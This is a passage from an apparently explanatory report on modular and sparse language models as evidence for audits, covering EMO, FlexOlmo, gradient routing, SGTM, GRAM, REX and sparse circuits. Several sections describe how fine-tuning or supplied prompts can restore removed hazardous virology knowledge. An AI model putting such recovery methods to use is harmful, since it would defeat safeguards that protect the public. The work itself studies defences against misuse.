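The final EMO model has 14 billion weights, of which about 1 billion are active for any token. Each layer has 128 experts, including one that is always on. Wang and colleagues trained it on a trillion tokens, alongside a standard model with the same architecture and data. The two models scored similarly with all their experts available. EMO scored 42.8% on MMLU against 42.4% for the standard model, but was slightly behind on the other four sets of tests, such as school mathematics problems, where it scored 12.0% against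 13.9%.

The difference between EMO and a standard model appeared when the researchers removed experts. To choose a subset for a subject, they ran some sample questions through the model, ranked the experts by average probability and discarded the rest. One sample prompt with a few worked examples was enough to make the choice. EMO lost about 1 point with 25% of its experts and about 3 points with 12.5%. When asked how many more hours one boy had slept than another, a standard model with 8 experts per layer kept repeating the number 2005, while EMO with 8 experts gave the correct answer of 3. EMO got other problems wrong at that size, but its answers remained coherent.

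A more sophisticated method of choosing experts did not fix the standard model, which suggests that usable groups have to form during training. Wang and colleagues also tried adding the pool rule only in a final stage of 50 billion tokens, after a trillion tokens of ordinary training. The table gives average MMLU scores by the number of experts kept in each layer.

| Experts kept | EMO | Pool rule in the final stage only |
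|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8% | 42.3% |
| 64 | 42.5% | 41.3% |
| 32 | 41.4% | 38.8% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 35.4% |
| 8 | 36.1% | 32.1% |

Late training achieves much of the intended modularity, which matters to a developer that has already paid for an ordinary model and would rather not start again.

When Wang and colleagues repeated the grouping exercise that had found prepositions and articles in the standard model, they found that EMO's groups also had recognisable subjects, such as health and wellness, US politics and elections, and film and book reviews. An earlier design, ModuleFormer (2023), had the same aim and rewarded the model for making its choice of expert depend more strongly on the token. Its developers compared it only with models without experts. When Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce it, it did no better than a standard mixture and deteriorated badly with fewer than 40% of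 its experts.

EMO is an advance for component disclosure. A developer could give a rival the 16 experts per layer most relevant to programming, and the rival would have a working model to test. But the developer would also have to share the attention blocks and the always-on expert, which the subset needs to run and which the full model also uses for every other subject.

EMO is much less useful to an auditor who wants proof that a model lacks an ability. A subset of experts that can do mathematics alone is sufficient for mathematics, but it may not be necessary, because the 96 experts per layer left out of a 32-expert subset might also do mathematics tolerably well. Wang and colleagues suggest that a company could switch off the gambling experts in a children's product, or make biomedical experts available only to some users, but they did not test how much knowledge of a subject remains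 after its experts are removed.

It would probably know quite a lot, because every document trains the attention blocks and the expert that is always on. The random pool size also makes the boundaries loose. Since d averages about 67, a typical virology paper could draw on more than half of the experts in each layer. Gradient routing addresses this problem directly by controlling which weights each piece of training data may update.

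### FlexOlmo: experts that never meet in training

EMO's experts learn together from one collection of data. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) is designed to combine experts from organisations that cannot share their data, such as hospitals and banks. Earlier methods, including DEMix and BTX, also combined separately trained experts, but Shi and colleagues point out that those methods then need joint training on everyone's data.

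FlexOlmo starts with a public model. Each data owner copies the model's MLP blocks and sets up a mixture of two experts, the original and the copy. The owner freezes the original and the attention blocks, then trains only the copy and its row of the router on private data. Because every owner trains their expert alongside the same frozen one, the owners' experts also work reasonably well together.

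Merging the experts requires no further training. The router needs one row per expert, and each owner has already made one, starting from an average of numerical summaries of its own documents. Stacking the rows produces a complete router. During training, though, the router chose only between one private expert and the public one, so it may send too many tokens to a private expert when several are present. Shi and colleagues handle this by subtracting a small amount from each private expert's score. If the owners can identify public documents that resemble their private ones, a short round of extra training on those improves the router further.

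They tested the method with a public model of 7 billion weights and seven text collections that stood in for private data: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. The merged model had 37 billion weights and averaged 52.4 across the tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for the best earlier method of combining separately trained models.

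A smaller experiment with four experts shows how separation affects performance. FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, while an ordinary mixture with free access to the same data averaged 51.5 but needed about twice the computing power. When Shi and colleagues limited the ordinary mixture to the same computing power as FlexOlmo, it got through only half of the data and averaged 46.3. FlexOlmo's experts needed to train beside the frozen partner, since a version whose experts had not done so averaged 38.8, barely above the public model's 36.9.

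FlexOlmo's public core is useful for component disclosure because an auditor who receives a FlexOlmo expert can attach it to the public model and test it immediately, while the owner reveals only the expert. However, the core, where much of a model's general ability lies, can no longer be a trade secret.

The experts are large, however, each with as many MLP weights as the public model. This became a problem for Danish Foundation Models, a project that develops open language models for Danish. As Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) explains, Danish hospitals, universities and public bodies hold much of the text that such models need but often cannot share it. The project wants people to download only the languages and subjects they need and run the combination on their own machines. (Ai2, the institute that made FlexOlmo, took no part in the Danish research.)

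The project's answer, *FlexMoRE* (Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026), shrinks the experts. It subtracts the public expert's weights from a private expert's, which leaves only what the private training changed. It then approximates this difference by multiplying two much thinner matrices. A difference with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns contains 16 million numbers. Two thinner matrices with a shared dimension, or rank, of 64 would contain about half a million in total.

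In the best configuration, the combined model shrank from 33.27 billion weights to 10.75 billion, and its average score rose slightly, from 45.46 to 47.18. Reasoning tasks needed a higher rank than knowledge tasks. These results come from compressing six existing FlexOlmo experts, and the method has not yet been tested on the Danish institutions' own data. Smaller experts would also suit disclosure, since an owner could hand over a compact record of what its data added to the public model.

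FlexOlmo lets a data owner withdraw as easily as join. Deleting an expert and its row of the router removes everything the model learned from that owner's data, because the data was never used to train any other weights. When Shi and colleagues deleted the news expert, the model became worse at writing news and performed about the same on other tasks.

This guarantee covers only data, but the auditor needs one that covers what the model has learned. The public training set excluded news articles, yet the public model scored 76.0 on the news-writing test, not far below the 80.7 of the full model with its news expert. Training on educational text also raised a model's mathematics score from 8.1 to 13.1 without any of the mathematics collection. If one owner contributed all the virology papers and later withdrew them, the model could still have learned a fair amount of virology from everyone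 else's biology textbooks.

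## Confining a capability to weights that can be removed

Deleting a FlexOlmo expert removes one owner's data, but an auditor needs proof that the knowledge itself is gone. Parameter isolation is the strongest existing method for addressing this problem, and therefore the location condition. The developer trains the network to store a chosen kind of knowledge in a designated set of weights, and can then remove that knowledge by setting those weights to zero.

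Researchers compare parameter isolation with two other ways to produce a model that lacks some knowledge. Data filtering removes the relevant texts from the data before training. Unlearning adjusts the weights of a trained model until it does badly on the unwanted subject. A widely used unlearning method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), pushes the model's activations on hazardous text in random directions while holding its activations on other text steady.

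Unlearning takes little compute, but a small amount of fine-tuning often undoes it. Data filtering has longer-lasting effects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical tokens from the training data and found that this slowed their largest models' learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in compute. The effect grew with model size.

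A developer that filters out virology but also wants a virology model for vaccine researchers needs a second training run. Parameter isolation can produce both models from one run, as *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out. Filtering also depends on accurate labels, which are hard to get. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, cite a classifier that catches 98% of hazardous biology texts. Only 44% of the texts it flags are hazardous, and a developer that relied on it would discard over 8% of the training data.

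### Gradient routing and absorption

During training, an algorithm computes a gradient for every weight, which measures how a small change in that weight would change the loss. It then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Ordinarily, any text can change any weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed multiplying the gradients by a mask that depends on the text. In simplified form:

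change in weight = − learning rate × mask × gradient

Training on the text updates a weight as usual if its mask value is 1 and does not update it if the value is 0. The model still uses all its weights to predict the text, so the mask affects only which weights are updated.

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on images of handwritten digits. Their network compressed each image into 32 numbers and rebuilt the image from them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 to the last 16. To check the separation, they trained a separate decoder, which they call a certificate, to rebuild the images from only the last 16 numbers. It rebuilt the digits 5 to 9 well but produced almost the same output for every digit from 0 to 4. An auditor could run a similar check by trying hard to recover the supposedly missing knowledge from the part of the network that remains.

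In a language model with 303 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream. After training, the words most closely associated with that number also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had routed only "California". They call this effect absorption. They suggest that if a developer routes some virology papers to a module, the module develops features that help to predict virology text in general. Those features are also active on other virology papers, including unlabelled ones, and improve the model's predictions there. This leaves less error to correct, so the rest of the network learns less virology.

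Absorption gives gradient routing an advantage when labels are incomplete. Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove its knowledge of stories that mention forests, trees or woodland. When they labelled only some of these stories, gradient routing removed more of this knowledge than filtering did, because the whole network can learn from any story that a filter misses. However, the model also got worse at other stories, more so as they routed more text.

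Their virology test shows how serious this damage can be. In a model with 700 million weights, they routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Removing those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on texts about biological hazards, but by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The loss rose more on hazard texts than on web text only after they repaired the model with some web text and then retrained it on two hazard texts. It was then 0.18 above its original level on hazard texts and 0.03 above it on web text. The method had removed some virology knowledge, but an auditor who tested the model right after the ablation would have seen only general damage.

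### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues developed a version that does much less damage, called selective gradient masking, or SGTM. They begin by dividing up the weights. An attention block consists of several heads, which work in parallel and move different information between tokens. In their main experiment each layer had 32 heads and 4,096 MLP neurons, and they reserved one head and 64 neurons per layer for biology. They then sorted the training texts into three classes and treated each class differently:

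| Training text | When the model predicts | When the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All weights active | Only the biology weights change |
| Confidently labelled as something else | Biology weights at zero | Only the general weights change |
| Unlabelled | All weights active | All weights change |

The rule for biology texts prevents them from updating the general weights. The rule for texts confidently labelled as non-biology trains the general weights to work without the biology weights, so removing the biology weights later does little harm. For unlabelled texts, which make up most of the training data and include any biology the classifier missed, the method relies on absorption. After training, the developer permanently sets the biology weights to zero.

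SGTM also applies its masks later than Cloud and colleagues' version, computing all the gradients normally and then discarding the unwanted ones. The older version blocked gradients as they passed through the activations, which disturbed learning in the other weights too. When Shilov and colleagues ran it on the same data, it finished at about the level a filtered model had reached after 20% of its training.

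To measure how well absorption works, they trained models on stories in English and Spanish and then removed the Spanish. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After ablation, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio of these two numbers leakage:

leakage = 965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

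If a filter had missed the same text, the leakage would have been 1 by definition. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. When Shilov and colleagues switched off all the masks and looked at the gradients directly, Spanish text still changed mainly the Spanish weights, as the absorption account predicts.

### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

In the larger experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, of which 3.7% came from biology articles. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They expressed the results as compute penalties. A penalty of 95% means an ordinary model would have reached the same loss with 5% of its training compute.

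On biology, SGTM's penalty was 99%, slightly higher than the two filters' 95–96%. On medicine, chemistry and the environment it was 38%, compared with 7% for the weak filter and 67% for the strict one. On general subjects SGTM slowed training by about 6%, while the filtered models did slightly better than the ordinary one because they spent the same compute on fewer subjects. A 6% slowdown adds little to the cost of training a research model but could add millions of dollars for a leading commercial one.

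The 38% penalty is a measure of entanglement, the extent to which two subjects depend on the same knowledge. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, used SGTM to test whether entanglement increases the general performance lost when knowledge is removed. They trained six models that differed only in how much of the training used SGTM, then applied three unlearning methods to each. For the same amount of forgetting, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much general performance as the ordinary model under two of the methods, and about three quarters as much under the third. They acknowledge that SGTM may have changed the models in other ways.

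Shilov and colleagues also measured how much fine-tuning it took to restore the biology capability. They fine-tuned each model on equal parts biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as the ordinary model did.

| Method of removal | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

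Relearning biology after SGTM took two thirds as much text as the roughly 137 million tokens of biology in the whole training set. A model whose knowledge had only been suppressed should have recovered much sooner, as the RMU model did. Part of SGTM's resistance might come from the model being slightly worse overall, so the researchers repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same general performance. The SGTM model's biology loss then fell faster at first than the weakly filtered model's, before the two converged. This suggests that SGTM had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

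SGTM's standard settings are much less suitable for proving that a module contains a capability. Even with the biology weights in place, the model had an 85% compute penalty on biology. The few weights allowed to learn biology had not learned it well, so a developer could not use them to show a rival a strong capability. When Shilov and colleagues reserved more neurons and let biology texts change some shared weights, the penalty was 30% before ablation and 88% after. A developer therefore has to choose between a module with a strong capability and a model that retains very little of that capability after the module is removed.

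### GRAM and the compute ratio

Roland and colleagues built on SGTM with a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). They used it to train the network described earlier, which has a core and removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. During training, the label on each batch of text determines which module takes part.

For a batch of virology papers, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the batch, but the core learns from it only some of the time. For a batch of general text, the core predicts and learns, and occasionally a randomly chosen module joins in and learns as well. Developers control this process with three settings:

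- *Auxiliary spread* is the probability that the core also learns from a specialised batch.
- *Core robustness* is the probability that a random module joins a general batch.
- *Auxiliary factor* sets how often training draws on each specialised dataset.

Roland and colleagues report their results as compute ratios. They record the ordinary model's loss throughout its training and fit a curve to it:

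loss = A × (steps + s₀)^(−α)

where A, s₀ and α are constants that they estimate separately for each subject. The curve tells them how many steps the ordinary model needed to reach any given loss. Then

compute ratio = steps to reach the tested model's loss ÷ steps to reach the ordinary model's final loss

Suppose A is 10, s₀ is 0 and α is 0.1, and the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps. Its final loss on virology papers is 3.98. Suppose also that a GRAM model with its virology module off has a loss of 4.27. The ordinary model reached that loss at about 5,000 steps, so the compute ratio is 0.5. A gap of only 0.29 in loss therefore corresponds to half of the ordinary model's training.

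The settings involve the same compromise as SGTM. In a test on children's stories, raising the auxiliary spread from 0 to 1 improved the compute ratio from 0.88 to 1.04 on topics whose modules were on. It also raised the ratio from 0.69 to 0.89 on removed topics, because the core had learned them too. Core robustness works best at moderate values. At 0, the core did worse when a module was on, and at 1 it came to depend on the modules and did worse without them.

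For the test on virology and the other technical subjects, Roland and colleagues set the auxiliary spread to 0.5. The core therefore learned from about half of the virology batches, so even in a successful GRAM model, virology text has trained weights outside the virology module.

### Results with one and several modules

The children's stories came from Simple Stories, a synthetic collection of 2 million stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave four topics their own modules and pooled the rest. They compared GRAM with filtering and with two cheaper methods. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that makes the model as uncertain as possible about the unwanted topics. The LoRA method trains a core without the four topics, freezes it and then trains a small adapter for each topic, made of thin matrices like those in FlexMoRE. The table gives average compute ratios:

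| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results were very close to those of filtering, even though filtering required a separate model for each combination of topics. In one example, a boy wakes to a strange whirring outside his house. GRAM continued the story with a small, glowing alien when its module for alien encounters was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

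The model had a compute ratio of 0.77 on the topic it had supposedly lost, close to the 0.78 of filtered models that had never seen the topic. Filtered models can score this high because stories about aliens share most of their language with other children's stories. Without the filtered models' score for comparison, an auditor could not tell from the 0.77 whether the removal had worked.

For the more realistic test, the researchers trained the 800-million-weight network on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of the four technical subjects. With a module off, GRAM did about as badly on that module's subject as a filtered model and resisted fine-tuning about as well, but fine-tuning mostly reversed MaxEnt's removal. With the virology module on, the compute ratio on virology was about 0.98. GRAM produced all of these versions from one training run, whereas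 filtering needed five. In a few sentences the researchers chose as examples, the extra loss fell mainly on specialist words such as "latency" and "viral", and hardly at all on ordinary words.

LoRA did about as well as GRAM in this test, but it got worse at every subject when Roland and colleagues switched on all four of its adapters at once. GRAM's virology performance stayed the same with all four modules active, even though it had never trained that way. Four modules that can be combined without interfering with each other give 16 possible versions of the model, so a developer could show an auditor the exact version it sells to a particular group of customers.

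GRAM also did better with incomplete labels. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data for a model with 400 million weights, and used every module on batches without labels. With all the modules off, GRAM's compute ratio on the four subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA, which had to treat unlabelled text as general text. GRAM's ratio on general text was 0.96, against 0.99 for the other two. The researchers attribute the difference to absorption but have not confirmed this. They removed labels at random, but a real classifier might consistently miss one kind of virology paper, which would be harder for any module to absorb.

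*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) isolates much smaller pieces of knowledge. Its model has a shared backbone and a pool of extra neurons, and each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles activates its own combination of neurons from the pool. Switching off an article's combination removes facts found only in that article and leaves facts that other articles repeat. The method could support a claim that a model no longer relies on a particular copyrighted book. It suits the virology claim less well because textbooks and papers repeat most of the important facts about viruses, so the backbone would keep them.

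### Larger models and stronger elicitation

Roland and colleagues trained GRAM models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. The compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew. They suggest that small models spend most of their training learning general features of language, which they can learn from any text, while larger models also learn more that is specific to each subject. The evidence is weaker at the top of the range, where they trained only one model of each kind. At 5 billion weights, GRAM's virology score with the module on was also unexpectedly high, which they attribute to a change in how they combined gradients.

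Compute ratios compare each model with an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues note that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A regulator worried about weapons cares about absolute capability. A very large model could have a low compute ratio on virology and still be better at it than a small unrestricted model.

Removed subjects were also harder to recover from larger models, but the test was relatively weaker for those models. The researchers always fine-tuned on about half a million tokens per subject, which was more than a fifth of the virology text in the smallest model's original training data but only about 0.2% of that in the largest model's. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that this explains some of the trend. An auditor should therefore base the amount of elicitation on the resources a determined adversary could have,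 rather than keep it constant as models grow.

Relearning can also be slow for reasons other than missing knowledge. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a billion-weight model on filtered data and regularly interrupted the training with steps that made it worse at medical text. To catch up with an unfiltered model, it then needed over 20 times as many medical tokens as a model trained on filtered data without those steps. This is good for safety, but it means that relearning speed depends on how hard a model is to train on a subject as well as how little it knows about it. An auditor who uses slow relearning as evidence that knowledge is absent needs to know how the developer trained the model.

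### Separating knowledge in an existing model

SGTM and GRAM both require training from scratch, and their experiments measured only loss. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) avoids both limitations with REX, a method for mixtures of experts that have already been trained. REX copies the experts that hazardous text activates more than general text does, and weakens the originals. In further training, hazardous text changes only the copies, and general text changes only the original experts. The developer then removes the copies and uses a light round of RMU to suppress any hazardous capability that remains.

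Jin and colleagues tested REX on three open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Removing the copies lowered Qwen3.5's score on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, by 48.4 percentage points. Its score on MMLU changed by less than 3 points. They then fine-tuned the model on 250 million tokens, using the standard kind of training that turns a raw model into a usable product. The WMDP-Bio score of a version treated only with RMU rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%, while the REX version's score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%.

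This is encouraging, because Roland and colleagues say they do not know whether such fine-tuning would preserve or erode GRAM's separation. But REX keeps the hazardous experts attached during the fine-tuning and removes them afterwards, so those experts can absorb hazardous knowledge that would otherwise spread. The result shows that a developer can finish its product without losing the separation, but an outsider might still restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the public version on hazardous text. Some of that knowledge stays in the attention blocks, which REX does not retrain when it moves the rest. The final RMU step suppresses what remains, but fine-tuning can often reverse this suppression.

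### Using a removable module as evidence

All of these researchers wanted to limit misuse, and neither Shilov and colleagues nor Roland and colleagues tested their method as a means of disclosure. They assume that the user may be an adversary and that the developer wants the separation to work, but an auditor cannot assume the latter. Still, their results suggest two kinds of evidence a developer could offer.

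The developer could show the auditor a version of the model without the virology module. The auditor would test it, fine-tune it by the agreed amount and measure how much virology knowledge it regained. Ideally, the auditor would compare the results with those of a model of the same size trained on data with the virology filtered out, but training one would cost as much as the second run the developer was trying to avoid. The developer could more cheaply train small GRAM and filtered models on the same data and show that their results match. The auditor would then have to trust that the match holds at full size, and researchers have checked it only up to 5 billion weights. The auditor would also need to know what the developer had labelled as virology. Roland and colleagues used papers from one biomedical archive, and a different choice would have removed different knowledge.

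Alternatively, the developer could show that a module holds a capability by letting a rival test the model with the module on and then off. GRAM suits this better than SGTM's standard settings, because its virology module brought performance almost up to the ordinary model's level. But nobody has yet shown that a GRAM module helps a model complete difficult tasks, which is what the rival would want to see.

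Leading developers do not yet appear to use these methods in their products. Anthropic describes the GRAM results as preliminary in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, and says that it has not applied the method to any of its production models and may never do so. Roland and colleagues mention the engineering effort and added complexity as reasons a developer might decline to use such methods.

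A reader of the LessWrong post by Roland and colleagues asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models can keep learning or work out missing knowledge for themselves. A reply conceded that the problem applies equally to filtering, but argued that removal would still help, because someone who wanted dangerous instructions would first have to feed the model large amounts of virology, and the developer of a closed model could notice this. A developer who has released the weights can't monitor for it. Shilov and colleagues likewise expect SGTM to be vulnerable to users who supply the missing information in their prompts. A virology certificate should therefore specify whether the auditor tested the model alone or with textbooks and a search engine, because a model that reasons well may need very little help.

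Capabilities that no particular set of texts teaches are the hardest to confine. Cloud and colleagues note that general biology includes much of what someone would need to build a biological weapon, so it may be impossible to remove one capability without damaging the other. They claim only that gradient routing may offer a better compromise than filtering. A developer can at least collect virology papers and route them to a module, but to isolate Mythos Preview's skill at breaking into software, it would first have to decide which of the model's training data to label. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, need no labelled texts because they route whatever a monitor flags in the model's own output, but they aim to isolate a behaviour rather than knowledge.

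## Sparse circuits that expose how one behaviour works

A developer that has no texts to label may still be able to locate a behaviour after training, by finding the neurons and connections that produce it. It would then disclose a circuit instead of a block of knowledge. Circuits suit claims about the rules a model follows, because the right circuit could let an auditor see how the model decides whether to refuse a request, whereas removing a module shows only what the model can't do without it. But circuits in ordinary networks are usually large and tangled, which many researchers attribute to superposition.

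### Superposition

Superposition means that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, by giving each concept a pattern across several neurons. Suppose a network has only two neurons for three concepts:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation mark | 1 | 0 |
| Bracket | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Loop | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can check for a concept by multiplying each neuron's output by the number in that concept's row and adding the results. If the text contains only a bracket, the bracket check gives 1 and the other two give −0.5, which the network can treat as zero. If a bracket and a quotation mark occur together, both checks give only 0.5, so the arrangement depends on the concepts rarely coinciding.

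A developer could not disclose this network's bracket weights and keep its loop weights secret, because they are the same weights. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes the general hypothesis that an ordinary, dense network approximates a much larger network whose parts are untangled and sparsely connected.

Cammarata disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers misread the classic examples of superposition and that most neurons in modern models are understandable as they stand. In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (roughly, the positive and negative sides of each neuron) appeared to have one main job. Cammarata calls the claim a working hypothesis and notes that the figure depends on what counts as one job. Even if the claim is right, a single behaviour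 might need thousands of these neurons, so a developer would still have to find a circuit small enough to disclose.

### Training with most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained transformers in which most weights are zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons. (A mixture of experts is not sparse in this sense, because almost all the weights inside its experts are nonzero.)

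The researchers began with a dense network. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring sign, and set the rest to zero. A weight at zero could return if a later update made it large enough. They usually lowered the number of nonzero weights gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. At that rate, a matrix of 4 million weights would have 4,000 nonzero weights.

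The models learned from Python code written by larger OpenAI models. Gao and colleagues devised 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, the model must close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, depending on how the string began. In another, it must close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. In a third, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

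To find the circuit for each task, they treated the network as nodes joined by edges. A node is a neuron, one of the numbers inside an attention head, or a point where a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight. Every node has a mask, which either leaves the node alone or freezes it at its average activation over the training data. An algorithm then searches for the masks that minimise

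task loss + c × number of nodes kept

where c sets how much a small circuit counts relative to an accurate one. A mask that jumps between 0 and 1 gives no useful gradient, so the algorithm computes gradients as if the jump were a smooth curve. Gao and colleagues generally looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct answer.

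These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on general code. Making a model sparser at a fixed size shrank its circuits but made it less capable. Making it wider with the same number of nonzero weights shrank its circuits and made it more capable.

### The circuit for closing a string

The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. When the model reads an opening quotation mark, its first MLP block computes two numbers. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects quotes. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records the type.

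A later attention head moves this information to the end of the string. An attention head computes a key and a value for each token. The key helps determine how much attention later tokens pay to that token, and the value is the information they receive from it. This head uses the quote detector as its key and the quote type as its value. The last token of the string therefore attends to the opening quote and receives its type, and the model predicts the matching closing quote.

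An auditor could check all of this by hand. But the circuit's main components (the two neurons, and one channel each for the key and the value) have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. The same components could serve other functions through the other 32. Gao and colleagues checked the nodes on general code and found that some, but not all, kept exactly one meaning there.

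They chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about one researcher-day interpreting each in this way. Even among these, the circuit that tracks a variable's type was harder to interpret, with 100 edges connecting its main channels to the rest of the network.

### Testing sufficiency and necessity

A circuit is *sufficient* for a task if the model still performs the task when everything outside the circuit is frozen. It is *necessary* if the model fails when only the circuit is frozen. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, measure both with the margin, meaning how much higher the model scores correct answers than wrong ones on average:

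sufficiency = margin with only the circuit active ÷ margin of the whole model

necessity = margin of the whole model − margin with the circuit frozen

Suppose the whole model has a margin of 4. If the circuit alone has a margin of 3.6, its sufficiency is 0.9. If freezing the circuit reduces the model's margin to 0.5, its necessity is 3.5.

An auditor who receives only the circuit can test whether it is sufficient for the task. The frozen nodes contribute fixed numbers, so the developer can supply these with the circuit and disclose little else. A good result proves that this mechanism can do the task, which may be all a rival wants to know, but it doesn't prove that the full model does the task this way.

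The auditor needs the whole model to test necessity, because the test measures what the rest of the network does without the circuit. The developer would have to run the test and report the result, or let the auditor run it on the developer's premises. This is the more important test for claims that a model lacks an ability or always follows a certain rule, because a second route through the network could produce the same behaviour or bypass the rule.

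Gao and colleagues found that freezing their circuits severely damaged performance on the tasks. Yan and colleagues got mixed results when they trained their own sparse model, with far more nonzero weights. On two of four tasks, completing a Python function's documentation and naming the person who receives something in a sentence, freezing the circuit made almost no difference or slightly improved the margin. An auditor who had seen only those circuits could not have known this.

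Both tests also depend on how nodes are frozen. Gao and colleagues held each frozen node at its average value. A stricter test, causal scrubbing, replaces that value with values from randomly chosen inputs. It also swaps values that the explanation treats as equivalent, to check that the model's answers stay the same. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass this test. Either method could miss a hidden component that is inactive on the test examples.

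A convincing explanation is weak evidence by itself. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that many interpretability methods, including some that intervene on the network, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. An auditor could ask the developer to apply its interpretability method to an untrained network as well, and discount the original explanation if the new one looks equally good.

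### Predicting failures from a circuit

Gao and colleagues used the bracket-counting circuit to predict mistakes that the model then made, which is better evidence than a plausible explanation alone. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages the detector's output over all the preceding tokens. A second head compares this average with a threshold, and the model closes two brackets instead of one if the average is high enough.

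Averaging is an unreliable way to count brackets. In an example with invented numbers, the model closes two brackets if the average is above 0.075 and one if it is below. Two opening brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, so the model correctly closes both. If the list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model closes only one. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a simple list makes the model close two brackets instead of one, because it raises the average from 0.05 to 0.1.

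Gao and colleagues tried both attacks on the full model, and both worked. An ordinary test set might not have included a very long list or a stray bracket in a comment, but an auditor with access to the circuit would know to try them.

The auditor could also use such predictions to check the disclosure itself, by giving the deployed model inputs on which the disclosed circuit should fail. Correct answers would show that the model does not work as the developer said. Wrong answers would be weaker evidence that it does, because Gao and colleagues found that the long-list attack also worked on dense models of similar ability.

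The bracket circuit was harder to isolate than the string one. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers left out components with another 1,217 edges because they judged them redundant. They think it would be difficult to trace this circuit without knowing the task in advance. An auditor looking for unknown behaviours would have to work without that knowledge.

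### Explaining individual weights

If individual weights had clear meanings, an auditor could start from the weights and discover what a model does. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested how often this is possible. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short rules describing those places. In a model trained on children's stories, for example, one weight mattered mostly around words such as "called" and "shouted".

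They then scored each rule on two measures. Removing the weight everywhere raises the model's loss. *Recovery* is the share of this increase that disappears when they restore the weight only where the rule applies. *Inverse* is the share that disappears when they restore it everywhere else.

score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

A rule with a recovery of 0.8 and an inverse of 0.1 scores 0.8. To pass, a rule must score at least 0.75 and apply to no more than half of all tokens. Without the second requirement, the rule "always" would get a perfect score.

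Many rules fit only the text they were based on, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested each one again on ten fresh samples. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights whose rules passed on one fresh sample and the percentage whose rules passed reliably across ten.

| Model | One fresh sample | Ten fresh samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model of Python code, from Gao and colleagues | 35.3% | 15.0% |
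| Sparse model of children's stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
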